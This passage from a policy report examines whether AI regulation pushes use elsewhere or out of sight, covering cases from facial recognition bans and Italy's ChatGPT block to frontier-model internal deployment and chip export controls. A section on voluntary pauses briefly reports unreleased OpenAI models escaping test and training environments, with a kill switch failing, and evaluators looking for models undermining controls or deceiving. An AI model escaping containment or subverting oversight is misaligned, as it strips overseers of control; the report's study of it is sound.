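
There seems to be no research on where Woebot's users went, but surveys show that many people ask general chatbots for this kind of help. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It estimated that 19.2%, or about 8 million people, had asked an AI chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier in a survey with slightly different wording. Use was therefore already common before Woebot closed, and one app's closure could explain very little of the increase.

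Estimates for adults are higher but less reliable. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 adults under 50 used AI for mental health support at least once a week. Their respondents came from a commercial online panel, and people who take surveys online may be more interested in chatbots. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys of adults whose results range from 24% to 47%.

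Some people may be using chatbots in place of professional care. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 28% of the 511 people who used AI and had seen a professional thought they had seen professionals less often since they started using it. But in McBain and colleagues' survey, people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Nearly two-thirds of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody, so their doctors would often not know what advice they had already received.

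If Woebot's users moved to general chatbots, it is unclear whether they became less safe. The *Living Meta-Framework* describes tests in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five sensitive prompts and did worst on those involving delusions. Woebot's scripts would have limited what it could say, but they also limited how well it could respond to something unexpected. The FDA had not evaluated Woebot either. A fair comparison would give the two kinds of chatbot to similar groups of users and track their outcomes.

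Another therapy app, Ash, made the displacement argument directly to its users. When Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, Ash blocked people there and asked them to email their legislators. According to Fortune (2025), Ash told them the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Ash wanted the law changed, but its complaint is reasonable if the law stops products that call themselves therapy while general chatbots can still have the same conversations.

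Some therapy apps close for reasons other than regulation. Joe Braidwood shut down his own app, Yara AI, after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down after deciding*). Attributing both Yara's and Woebot's 2025 closures to regulation would therefore overstate its effect.

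## What happens when a technology is banned or blocked outright?

A company that meets the FDA's requirements, however expensive they are, can sell its product, but the only way to comply with a ban is to stop. Anyone who doesn't stop must either move the activity somewhere the ban doesn't apply or break the ban.

An outright ban makes displacement and concealment easier to recognise than they are under New York's hiring law, where a missing audit proves little. If a city forbids its police to use facial recognition and an officer uses it anyway, there is usually much less dispute about whether the officer broke the rule.

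In the choice model, a ban removes the option to comply. In case (b), organisations complied for 60 of the 100 uses and dropped the rest. If the government replaces the assessment with an equally well-enforced ban, hiding a use still has an expected cost of 60. Organisations therefore stop the 60 uses worth less than that and secretly continue the 40 most valuable, all of which they previously assessed. If a substitute delivers 40% of each use's value, as in case (c), organisations switch all 100 uses to it under the ban, compared with about 67 under the assessment requirement.

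A permanent ban has no built-in end, though lawmakers can repeal it, as Virginia and New Orleans did with their bans on police facial recognition, according to Fortune (2025). A moratorium ends when someone meets a condition, such as completing a safety review, or on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. People who expect a moratorium to end soon can wait, so they have less reason to invest in a lasting workaround. If it depends on a condition, they may also be able to end it sooner by meeting that condition.

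### Police searches through other agencies

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, such as one from a shop's security camera, with a database that can hold millions of faces. By May 2024, 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to stop their police from using it. They worried about its accuracy, especially for people of colour. The software had played a part in the wrongful arrests of at least seven people, six of them Black.

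In a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2024) found that police in Austin and San Francisco had turned to other agencies for facial recognition searches despite their cities' bans. Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in nearby Leander. They explicitly asked for the search in at least six cases, and it is unclear whether they asked in the other seven. San Francisco police made at least five requests to outside agencies, none of which produced a match.

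The Austin searches are better described as concealment than displacement, even though officers in Leander ran them. Austin's rules also forbid city employees to use information obtained from facial recognition, except in emergencies that the city manager approves, so moving the searches to another town didn't take them outside the ban. Austin's police department told MacMillan that nobody had authorised the searches and that it would review them.

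Some local bans on facial recognition may still let police request results from outside organisations. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 local bans and found six cities where officials thought police could still receive such results. Pittsburgh's ban, for example, does not apply to databases and software that other government bodies run. One council member voted for the ban but complained that it would not stop facial recognition. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief believed that officers could use results from other agencies and from businesses. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the city's ban had no such exception, because it forbids police to spend any resources, including staff time, on facial recognition.

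Portland, Oregon, tried to limit the alternatives by also banning facial recognition in shops, restaurants and other private places open to the public. Without such a rule, a shop can identify a suspect with its own software and pass the name to the police.

Displacement can make a search less reliable as well as harder to trace. The head of Clearview AI, which supplied Leander's software, warned customers that sharing results with people untrained in facial recognition could lead to more mistakes. An officer who receives possible matches by email may know little about how the software chose them. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants that an algorithm identified them, so defendants may never learn there is a match to challenge.

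San Francisco's searches became known because the city requires its police to report their use of surveillance technology each year. The department admitted that the requests had broken the rules, but the city imposed no penalty. The former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, suspected that officers also got results indirectly by circulating photographs of suspects, which other agencies might search without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But a regional intelligence centre once identified a suspect from a San Francisco police bulletin in this way, though the police said their own officers had already recognised him.

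Nobody knows how many searches the bans prevented. If San Francisco's police ran only the five searches they reported, the ban stopped 99% of searches had they otherwise run 500, but only half had they otherwise run ten. As Fortune notes, most departments don't have to report their searches and few keep records, so there is often no earlier figure for comparison. The known cases show that some officers broke the bans, but they are weak evidence of how well the bans worked overall. Search logs from agencies like Leander's would help if they showed how many requests came from cities with bans, before and after each ban began.

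### Tracking clothes instead of faces

Police can also switch to a different technology. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025) describes Track, a Veritone tool that follows people through recorded video by their body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Veritone's chief executive said the idea came from asking how to help investigators who are not allowed to track faces. According to The Marshall Project (2025), Track falls outside most facial recognition laws because it doesn't rely on biometric data, such as measurements of faces or fingerprints.

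Track is only a partial substitute for facial recognition. It can follow a person in a red coat from one camera to another, but it doesn't match that person's face to a name in a database. Unlike facial recognition, it works on footage in which no face is visible. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is almost as easy to follow by clothing as by face. A city that banned facial recognition to stop police from following people around might gain little if its police adopted Track.

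Veritone had 400 customers for Track, including police departments and universities, but that figure doesn't measure how many adopted it because facial recognition was banned. Some customers had no ban to avoid, and some may have wanted the tool because faces in their footage were blurred or hidden. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police were adopting it in places that ban facial recognition.

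### Italy blocks ChatGPT for a month

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train the chatbot. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected software developers, using public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Their first paper, from April 2023, compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

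*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced their earlier paper and, unlike the first, found no significant effect on overall output. It used data on more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April, leaving out the weekend on which the block began and the Easter holiday.

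| Group | Main result in Italy after the block |
|---|---|
| All users | No significant change in output |
| Less experienced users | Roughly 8% more likely to produce something on a given day; project owners accepted more of their changes |
| Experienced users | No significant change in output; somewhat less likely to resolve a reported problem |

The new estimate for all users rules out a large fall in activity, with a margin of error from about 4% fewer active users on a given day to about 9% more. The main measure records only whether someone produced anything that day, so it would miss a developer who wrote half as much code but still posted some. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried measures of quantity and got broadly similar results.

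They had changed several things, any of which could have affected the result. The new sample was over four times as large and no longer limited to professionals. They measured output by day instead of by hour, and averaged over four days instead of focusing on the first two. Splitting users by experience also showed that an average could hide effects in opposite directions. But the split is crude, because it counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, including veteran programmers who joined late.

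Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices did better without ChatGPT because they had been losing time on wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong, but also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The result concerns the ChatGPT of early 2023 and a block that lasted a month, so it is weak evidence of what developers would lose from a block today.

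Some developers probably evaded the block, some switched to other tools and some did without. Output data can't separate these groups, so the small overall effect also doesn't show that Italians stopped using ChatGPT or that they didn't need it. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a device appear to be in another country, jumped after the block, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. These increases don't show how many people reached ChatGPT this way, and many employers forbid these services on office computers. Developers could also use AI tools that the block did not cover, such as GitHub Copilot.

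### Following one hundred hours

A study of American adult websites gives a much fuller account of where people go. Since 2023, 25 states have required such sites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for official identification. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, which had the same effect on adults who used it there as a ban on one popular product.

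In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024 to compare devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with those in states where it was still available. They worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 most popular adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 | Closest response |
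|---|---|---|
| It was already at sites that never restricted access | About 50 | Continued use, because the site ignored the law |
| It continued at sites that had restricted access | About 30 | Continued use, mostly through circumvention |
| It moved to sites that ignored the law | About 10 | Displacement |
| It ended | About 10 | Abstention |

Half of the hours were therefore never affected. The laws penalise websites, not visitors, and the two largest sites that ignored them belong to a company based in the Czech Republic. It was unclear whether American states could sue foreign companies. If enforcement had reached those sites, many more hours could have been affected.

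About three-fifths of the time people had spent on sites that restricted access continued there, a fifth moved to other sites and a fifth ended. The 54% fall at Pornhub therefore overstates the laws' effect, although total use did fall. Nearly all the displaced time went to the two big noncompliant sites. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, although they could see visits to more than 200,000 of them. That matters for safety because critics of bans often worry that they push people towards something much worse.

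The 30 hours is the least certain figure. The researchers could not see whether a device was using a VPN, so they counted all the time that remained at restricted sites as circumvention. People probably spent some of that time looking at the page that announced the shutdown. Some was lawful, since in Louisiana Pornhub checked visitors' ages instead of blocking them. Errors in a device's recorded location could also add to the total, but the results barely changed when the researchers used only places where they knew the state more reliably.

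The records also miss private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most visits to Pornhub come from phones. The estimates cover only the first two months after each shutdown. Most importantly, every participant was an adult, whereas the laws are meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also cut back less. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than on those in homes without, which suggests that teenagers might cut back more.

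An earlier study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), had to rely on Google searches, comparing states with and without age verification laws. Three months after a law passed, searches were down 51% for the main compliant site, up 48.1% for a large noncompliant site and up 23.6% for VPNs.

The two studies found changes in the same directions, and the 51% fall in searches is close to the 54% fall in time spent on Pornhub. But the three search figures are percentages of different starting points, so they cannot be added up to show where people went. A 48% rise at a smaller site can replace much less than half of what a larger site lost. Searches for a VPN may also have nothing to do with adult websites, and Google may place VPN users in the wrong state. Lang and colleagues could conclude only that overall use had probably fallen, whereas the browsing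 records showed a fall of about a tenth.

These proportions depend on the product. Adult websites are free and easy to swap for one another, and a visitor at home risks very little by evading a block. General-purpose chatbots are similar in both respects. A hospital would find a banned triage tool harder to replace, and its patients, staff or regulators might notice if it kept using the tool. Bans on some products may therefore stop more than a tenth of their use.

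### Limits on stem cell research

Restrictions on research can move the work to other funders and countries. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to create new lines, so this was not a ban or a full moratorium. But many considered the approved lines less promising, and most were contaminated with mouse cells.

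Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early studies in the field. For comparison, they used research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that was also an American breakthrough from 1998 but was not affected by the policy. They estimated that American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

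Researchers at leading universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with foreign partners lost less initially. Harvard and other wealthy institutions raised private money. Scientists who used this money for new cell lines while also taking federal money had to run two separate laboratories. Like the cost of an assessment, this was a fixed cost, and it was presumably harder for a small university to bear. The national total could therefore have returned to normal despite a lasting change in who did the research.

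The 35% to 40% figure is uncertain, partly because Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for stem cell research at the time, which could make American work look weaker by comparison. Furman and colleagues found no large policy changes abroad that coincided with Bush's, but gradual growth in foreign support could still have affected the figure. Their method also can't track scientists who left for an entirely different line of work.

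Bush's restriction lasted until Barack Obama lifted it in 2009. It had no scientific or ethical condition for ending, so researchers who wanted it lifted had to persuade the president or wait for a new one. OpenAI, by contrast, was able to shorten the block it faced in Italy by answering a regulator's questions.

### AI moratoria in schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI for the school year. New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). It has exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English, among others, and up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots. Los Angeles restricted AI for students of all ages, but *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios,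 2026) reports that its moratorium applies to school devices.

Before imposing these moratoriums, the New York and Los Angeles school districts had already blocked ChatGPT once, within weeks of its release in late 2022 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By August 2023, New York's schools chancellor had embraced the tool and Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

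There seem to be no published figures yet on how much students have used AI since the new moratoria began. Their use could move to personal devices, since a child who can't use a chatbot on a school laptop may have one on a phone at home. Los Angeles had previously let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools after a course on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. Some of those students may now use unapproved tools without supervision, much as employees use personal chatbots at work. Others may do their homework without AI, as many parents wanted.

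It is also hard to define what students must stop doing. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that translation apps, presentation software and Google's search results now include generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above search results, but a student can hardly avoid reading them. If a survey counted every such encounter as use, the moratorium would look like a failure even if students had stopped asking chatbots to write their essays.

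New York has asked a group of educators, parents, students and others to study the moratorium and the pilots and recommend what to do in later years. The pilots will only show how high school students use five selected tools under a teacher's supervision. To find out what younger children do at home, the group would need to compare children's AI use outside school before and after September, or compare New York's children with similar children in districts that still allow AI.

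## Do duties on frontier AI developers move risk out of view?

Duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can leave some risks out of regulators' view. If a law requires an assessment only when a company releases a model, the company can delay the assessment by keeping the model for its own staff. Outsiders may then know least about the strongest models.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why this "internal deployment" can be riskier than a release. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, including models that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs. A public release leads to complaints, news stories and independent tests, but regulators learn about internal use mostly from the company.

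Internal use has already caused problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when a few staff used it. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also could not have caught an earlier security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models and it wants more access to them, but the case OpenAI described supports its argument.

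The July case is also a reason for caution about strict rules on internal use. A small trial among staff found failures that the formal tests had missed. If a law required a full assessment before any employee could try a model, companies might run fewer such trials and discover these failures after release.

### When would it pay to keep a model inside?

The choice model treats internal use as a substitute for release. Suppose releasing an AI model is worth $1 billion to a developer, and using it only internally is worth $400 million. An assessment required only on release would have to cost more than $600 million before the developer would choose never to release the model. Writing a safety report costs far less, so a duty triggered by release is more likely to prolong internal use than to prevent release.

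That could change as AI gets better at AI research. If a model speeds up a developer's own work, the developer may not want competitors to have it. If internal use alone were worth 995, an assessment costing 10 would be enough to make the developer keep the model internal.

### Which rules cover internal use?

The main laws impose duties that start at release and apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, known as a computing threshold.

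| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| On release | Detailed report to regulators | Public report | Public report |
| Internal use | Coverage disputed | Published framework and confidential summaries | Published framework and confidential summaries |

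The EU's position is the least clear. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above the threshold. These duties refer to placing a model on the market, but an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in day-to-day use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act covers internal models as an open question.

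Regulators might not learn much about internal models even if the rules cover them. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance requires a detailed report on a model when the company places it on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures. This seems inconsistent with their view that internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market, since the detailed report would then seem to be due as well.

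California's law covers internal use explicitly. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties. Large developers must also publish a framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use, and review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The California Legislature's summary of the bill adds that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

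New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers dropped an earlier test based on training costs above $100 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a developer's framework must address risks from internal use, among other risks. New York also requires large developers to register, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Unlike California's law, the New York act does not protect whistleblowers.

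These state laws therefore do address internal use, but they give outsiders few ways to check it. Neither law defines "extensively". The states receive summaries, usually every quarter, without the underlying test results, and have no independent way to verify them. Each company also decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, although staff may be retraining it and connecting it to new tools every week.

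OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows how much discretion this leaves developers. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. California's law gives that risk as only one example of the catastrophic risks from internal use, so OpenAI's wording looks narrower. The company also has a voluntary framework that doesn't depend on computing thresholds and may cover the rest.

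### What have developers and their customers done?

Restricted releases, such as those GovAI found for Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, are well documented. But offering a model only to selected customers is a poor way to avoid California's law, which counts giving it to any third party as deployment. Both models were unusually sensitive, so fear of misuse is a more likely motive than avoiding a report. Restricted releases still reduce outside scrutiny because fewer independent researchers can test the model.

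Companies also have unreleased models, as OpenAI's incidents show. Every model is unreleased for a time, so this doesn't show that a law caused the delay. Better evidence would be a longer gap between first staff use and release after a law took effect, compared with the gap for developers the law did not cover, but companies rarely publish when staff began using a model.

**Training below a threshold** is a predicted response. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model that uses 750 billion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. If it used 3 trillion parameters, it would need about 3.6 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

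A developer might stay under the 10^26 threshold for training computation deliberately, or because better engineering lets it use less. The Chinese company Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If such gains are common, capable models could fall outside the rules without anyone trying to avoid them. A cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest deliberate avoidance, but outsiders would need reliable figures for training computation to find it. The leading companies seem unlikely to limit their best models just to escape a reporting duty, but a smaller developer near the threshold has more reason to do so.

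**Switching to open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, is plausible because the substitutes are good. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest Anthropic and OpenAI systems. But customers also choose open models for their price and for control over their own data, so high use would not show that safety rules caused the switch. Records of what customers chose after American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw models in 2026 would be much better evidence, because some presumably had to find a replacement at short notice.

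### Renting chips abroad

The best-documented displacement in frontier AI comes from American export controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could legally rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, so they moved their computing there and continued the same work.

The American government had already covered part of this route. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which polices chip exports, confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips went to another country. A Chinese company that rented computing from someone else's data centre received no chips, so this requirement did not apply. As Stanciuc explains, Congress had given BIS powers over physical goods, and it was unclear whether those powers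 covered cloud computing.

After Kimi K3 appeared, a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using them remotely through a party in Thailand. BIS then began separate lists of countries where chips were being smuggled to China and countries where Chinese firms were renting them. Only smuggling was clearly illegal, and it is closer to concealment than to displacement, which is how Chinese firms were using rented chips.

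According to BIS (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

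Before the rule arrived, Chinese firms were trying to rent chip capacity abroad because they feared tighter restrictions, according to three unnamed people cited on 12 November in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot also reportedly looked at data centres in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moving there would not avoid the new rule, which applies worldwide and depends on who the customer is.

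Most reported effects of the rule are still forecasts. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. That suggests heavy reliance on rented chips, but nobody has published how much computing Chinese firms rented. Z.AI has already missed a November release date. This delay isn't good evidence of the rule's effect because one source blamed it partly on American companies' success in stopping others from training models on their systems' answers.

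The chip case shows that developers will move work across borders when the work is valuable and the substitute is nearly as good. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to required safety assessments. A Chinese company could not get the chips by testing its models and fixing their faults, so the controls worked more like a ban. An American developer can meet California's requirements by writing a framework and some reports, which is far cheaper than moving. Moving its researchers would not be enough to escape New York's act, because the act also covers models that companies deploy there.

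### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI has twice slowed its work in response to risks that appeared before release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first slowdown in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's voluntary framework.

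OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It followed another escape, this time from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By November, OpenAI required reviews both before staff could use a model and before its release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for each stage.

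These steps weaken the argument that nobody can assess internal models without crippling research. OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days and then resumed. But OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies, and a smaller developer might find the same review much harder. The pauses also followed actual incidents, so they don't show that the company would have stopped for a hypothetical risk.

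### Letting assessors in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that the company had given six staff of the evaluation organisation METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described work with four outside organisations.

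Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

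NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work than to independent assessment.

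The publication terms are better than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This makes readers less likely to mistake a suppressed finding for a clean result, a protection that New York's hiring audits lack.

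All of this happened under some government pressure. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, with independent audits and internal controls. OpenAI presents its assessor programme as fulfilling those commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

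Voluntary access shows that outside assessment of internal models is practical, but not how a company would behave if access were compulsory. OpenAI chose its assessors and agreed what each could examine. It broke no law by offering less than Altman had promised two months earlier. A binding duty could prevent that kind of backtracking and cover developers that never volunteered. It could also make a company more guarded if staff expected whatever they told an assessor to end up in court.

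## Which responses are desirable when safety is at stake?

How a response to an assessment requirement affects safety depends on how much harm the AI use does, how much of that harm an assessment would remove, and what the organisation would fall back on without the AI.

### Adding up the harm

The choice model included only what an organisation gains and loses. To compare the responses for society as a whole, we have to add the harm to outsiders and leave out fines, which only transfer money to the government.

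Suppose a use of an AI tool is worth 80 and does outside harm of 60. An assessment costs 40 and leads to changes that cut the harm to 10. A substitute delivers 40% of the tool's value and does harm of 30. Complying is then worth 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 to society, hiding the use is worth 80 − 60 = 20, and switching to the substitute is worth 32 − 30 = 2. Quitting is worth 0 if the fallback does no good or harm.

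| Response | Use worth 80 | Use worth 45 | Use worth 45, fallback does harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 30 | −5 | −5 |
| Hide | 20 | −15 | −15 |
| Switch | 2 | −12 | −12 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Complying is best for the more valuable use. For the use worth 45, quitting is best, because the cost of the assessment and the remaining harm add up to 50. But if quitting restores an older practice that does harm of 50, quitting becomes the worst choice and complying the best, even though complying still leaves a net loss of 5. Quitting would then be better than complying only if the older practice were worth more to the organisation than the tool, which is worth 45.

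The ranking also depends on the other assumptions. If the substitute harmed nobody, switching would be worth 32 for the first use and would narrowly beat complying. If the harm from the use were only 10 and an assessment would change nothing, moving the use to a category that needs no assessment would save 40. In this calculation, symbolic compliance is worse than hiding, because the harm stays at 60 and the paperwork is an added expense.

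Adding the numbers together treats a hospital's savings and a patient's injury as interchangeable. Many people would object to that, especially if the same group of patients bears most of the harm. The sum can show which response does the most good overall, but that response may still be unfair.

### What the sum leaves out about hiding

In the first column, hiding is worth only 10 less than complying. If the assessment reduced the harm by 30 instead of 50, complying would be worth 10, less than hiding. But this calculation leaves out several drawbacks of hiding.

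Other organisations can't learn from a hidden failure. Suppose ten hospitals use the same triage tool, and one of them tests it and publishes that it ranks some older patients too low. If this lets each of the other nine reduce harm by just 2 units, the test prevents another 18 units of harm, which is enough to make complying the better option again.

Hiding the use of AI also prevents injured people from seeking redress. A patient who doesn't know that software put her at the back of the queue cannot ask for a correction or sue. Compensation is a transfer, so it would not change the total, but it matters a great deal to her. The prospect of paying it also gives suppliers a reason to make safer tools.

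Undisclosed AI use also harms honest competitors. A supplier that pays 40 for an assessment has to recover the money from its customers, so a supplier that hides its AI use can charge less. If the honest supplier loses enough business, it may start hiding its use as well.

Concealing an accident can also damage confidence in a whole technology. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In one of them, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise failed to report the crash fully to the federal regulator.

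In the third column, hiding the tool still beats quitting it by 35. A doctor who secretly uses an unassessed tool may do less harm than one who obeys the rule and returns to a worse method. This is a good argument for open exceptions, such as the waiver that federal agencies can use when a safeguard would increase overall risk. Such exceptions keep the tool in use while still letting others learn from its failures.

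### When it pays to wait

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows how harmful the tool is. Suppose instead that it has an 80% chance of doing harm of 20 a year and a 20% chance of doing harm of 220. The average is still 60, so a use worth 80 a year still has an expected net value of 20. After one year, results from other hospitals will show which level of harm is correct.

| Fallback | Start now, able to stop after a year | Start now, unable to stop | Wait a year, then decide |
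|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 68 | 40 | 48 |
| Does harm of 50 a year | 58 | 40 | −12 |

The figures are expected totals over two years. With a harmless fallback, a hospital that waits gets nothing in the first year. It then has an 80% chance of learning that the tool is worth 60 a year, so its expected gain in the second year is 48. A hospital that starts now and can stop gets the same 48, plus 20 in the first year. If a hospital cannot stop once it has started, perhaps because it has dismissed the nurses who used to do the job, it risks being stuck with a very harmful tool, and waiting is better.

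When a mistake would be hard to reverse, there is a strong argument for abstaining temporarily, because waiting keeps the choice open. Economists call this benefit option value. A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, whereas a hospital can usually switch off a triage tool overnight.

Waiting has this value only if someone uses the time to learn. If nobody tests the tool, the hospital will lose a year's use of it and know no more at the end. The second row also shows that the delay can seriously harm patients if the existing practice is bad. A small, closely monitored trial is often better than either full use or a complete stop, because it produces information while limiting the harm.

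### Child seats on aircraft

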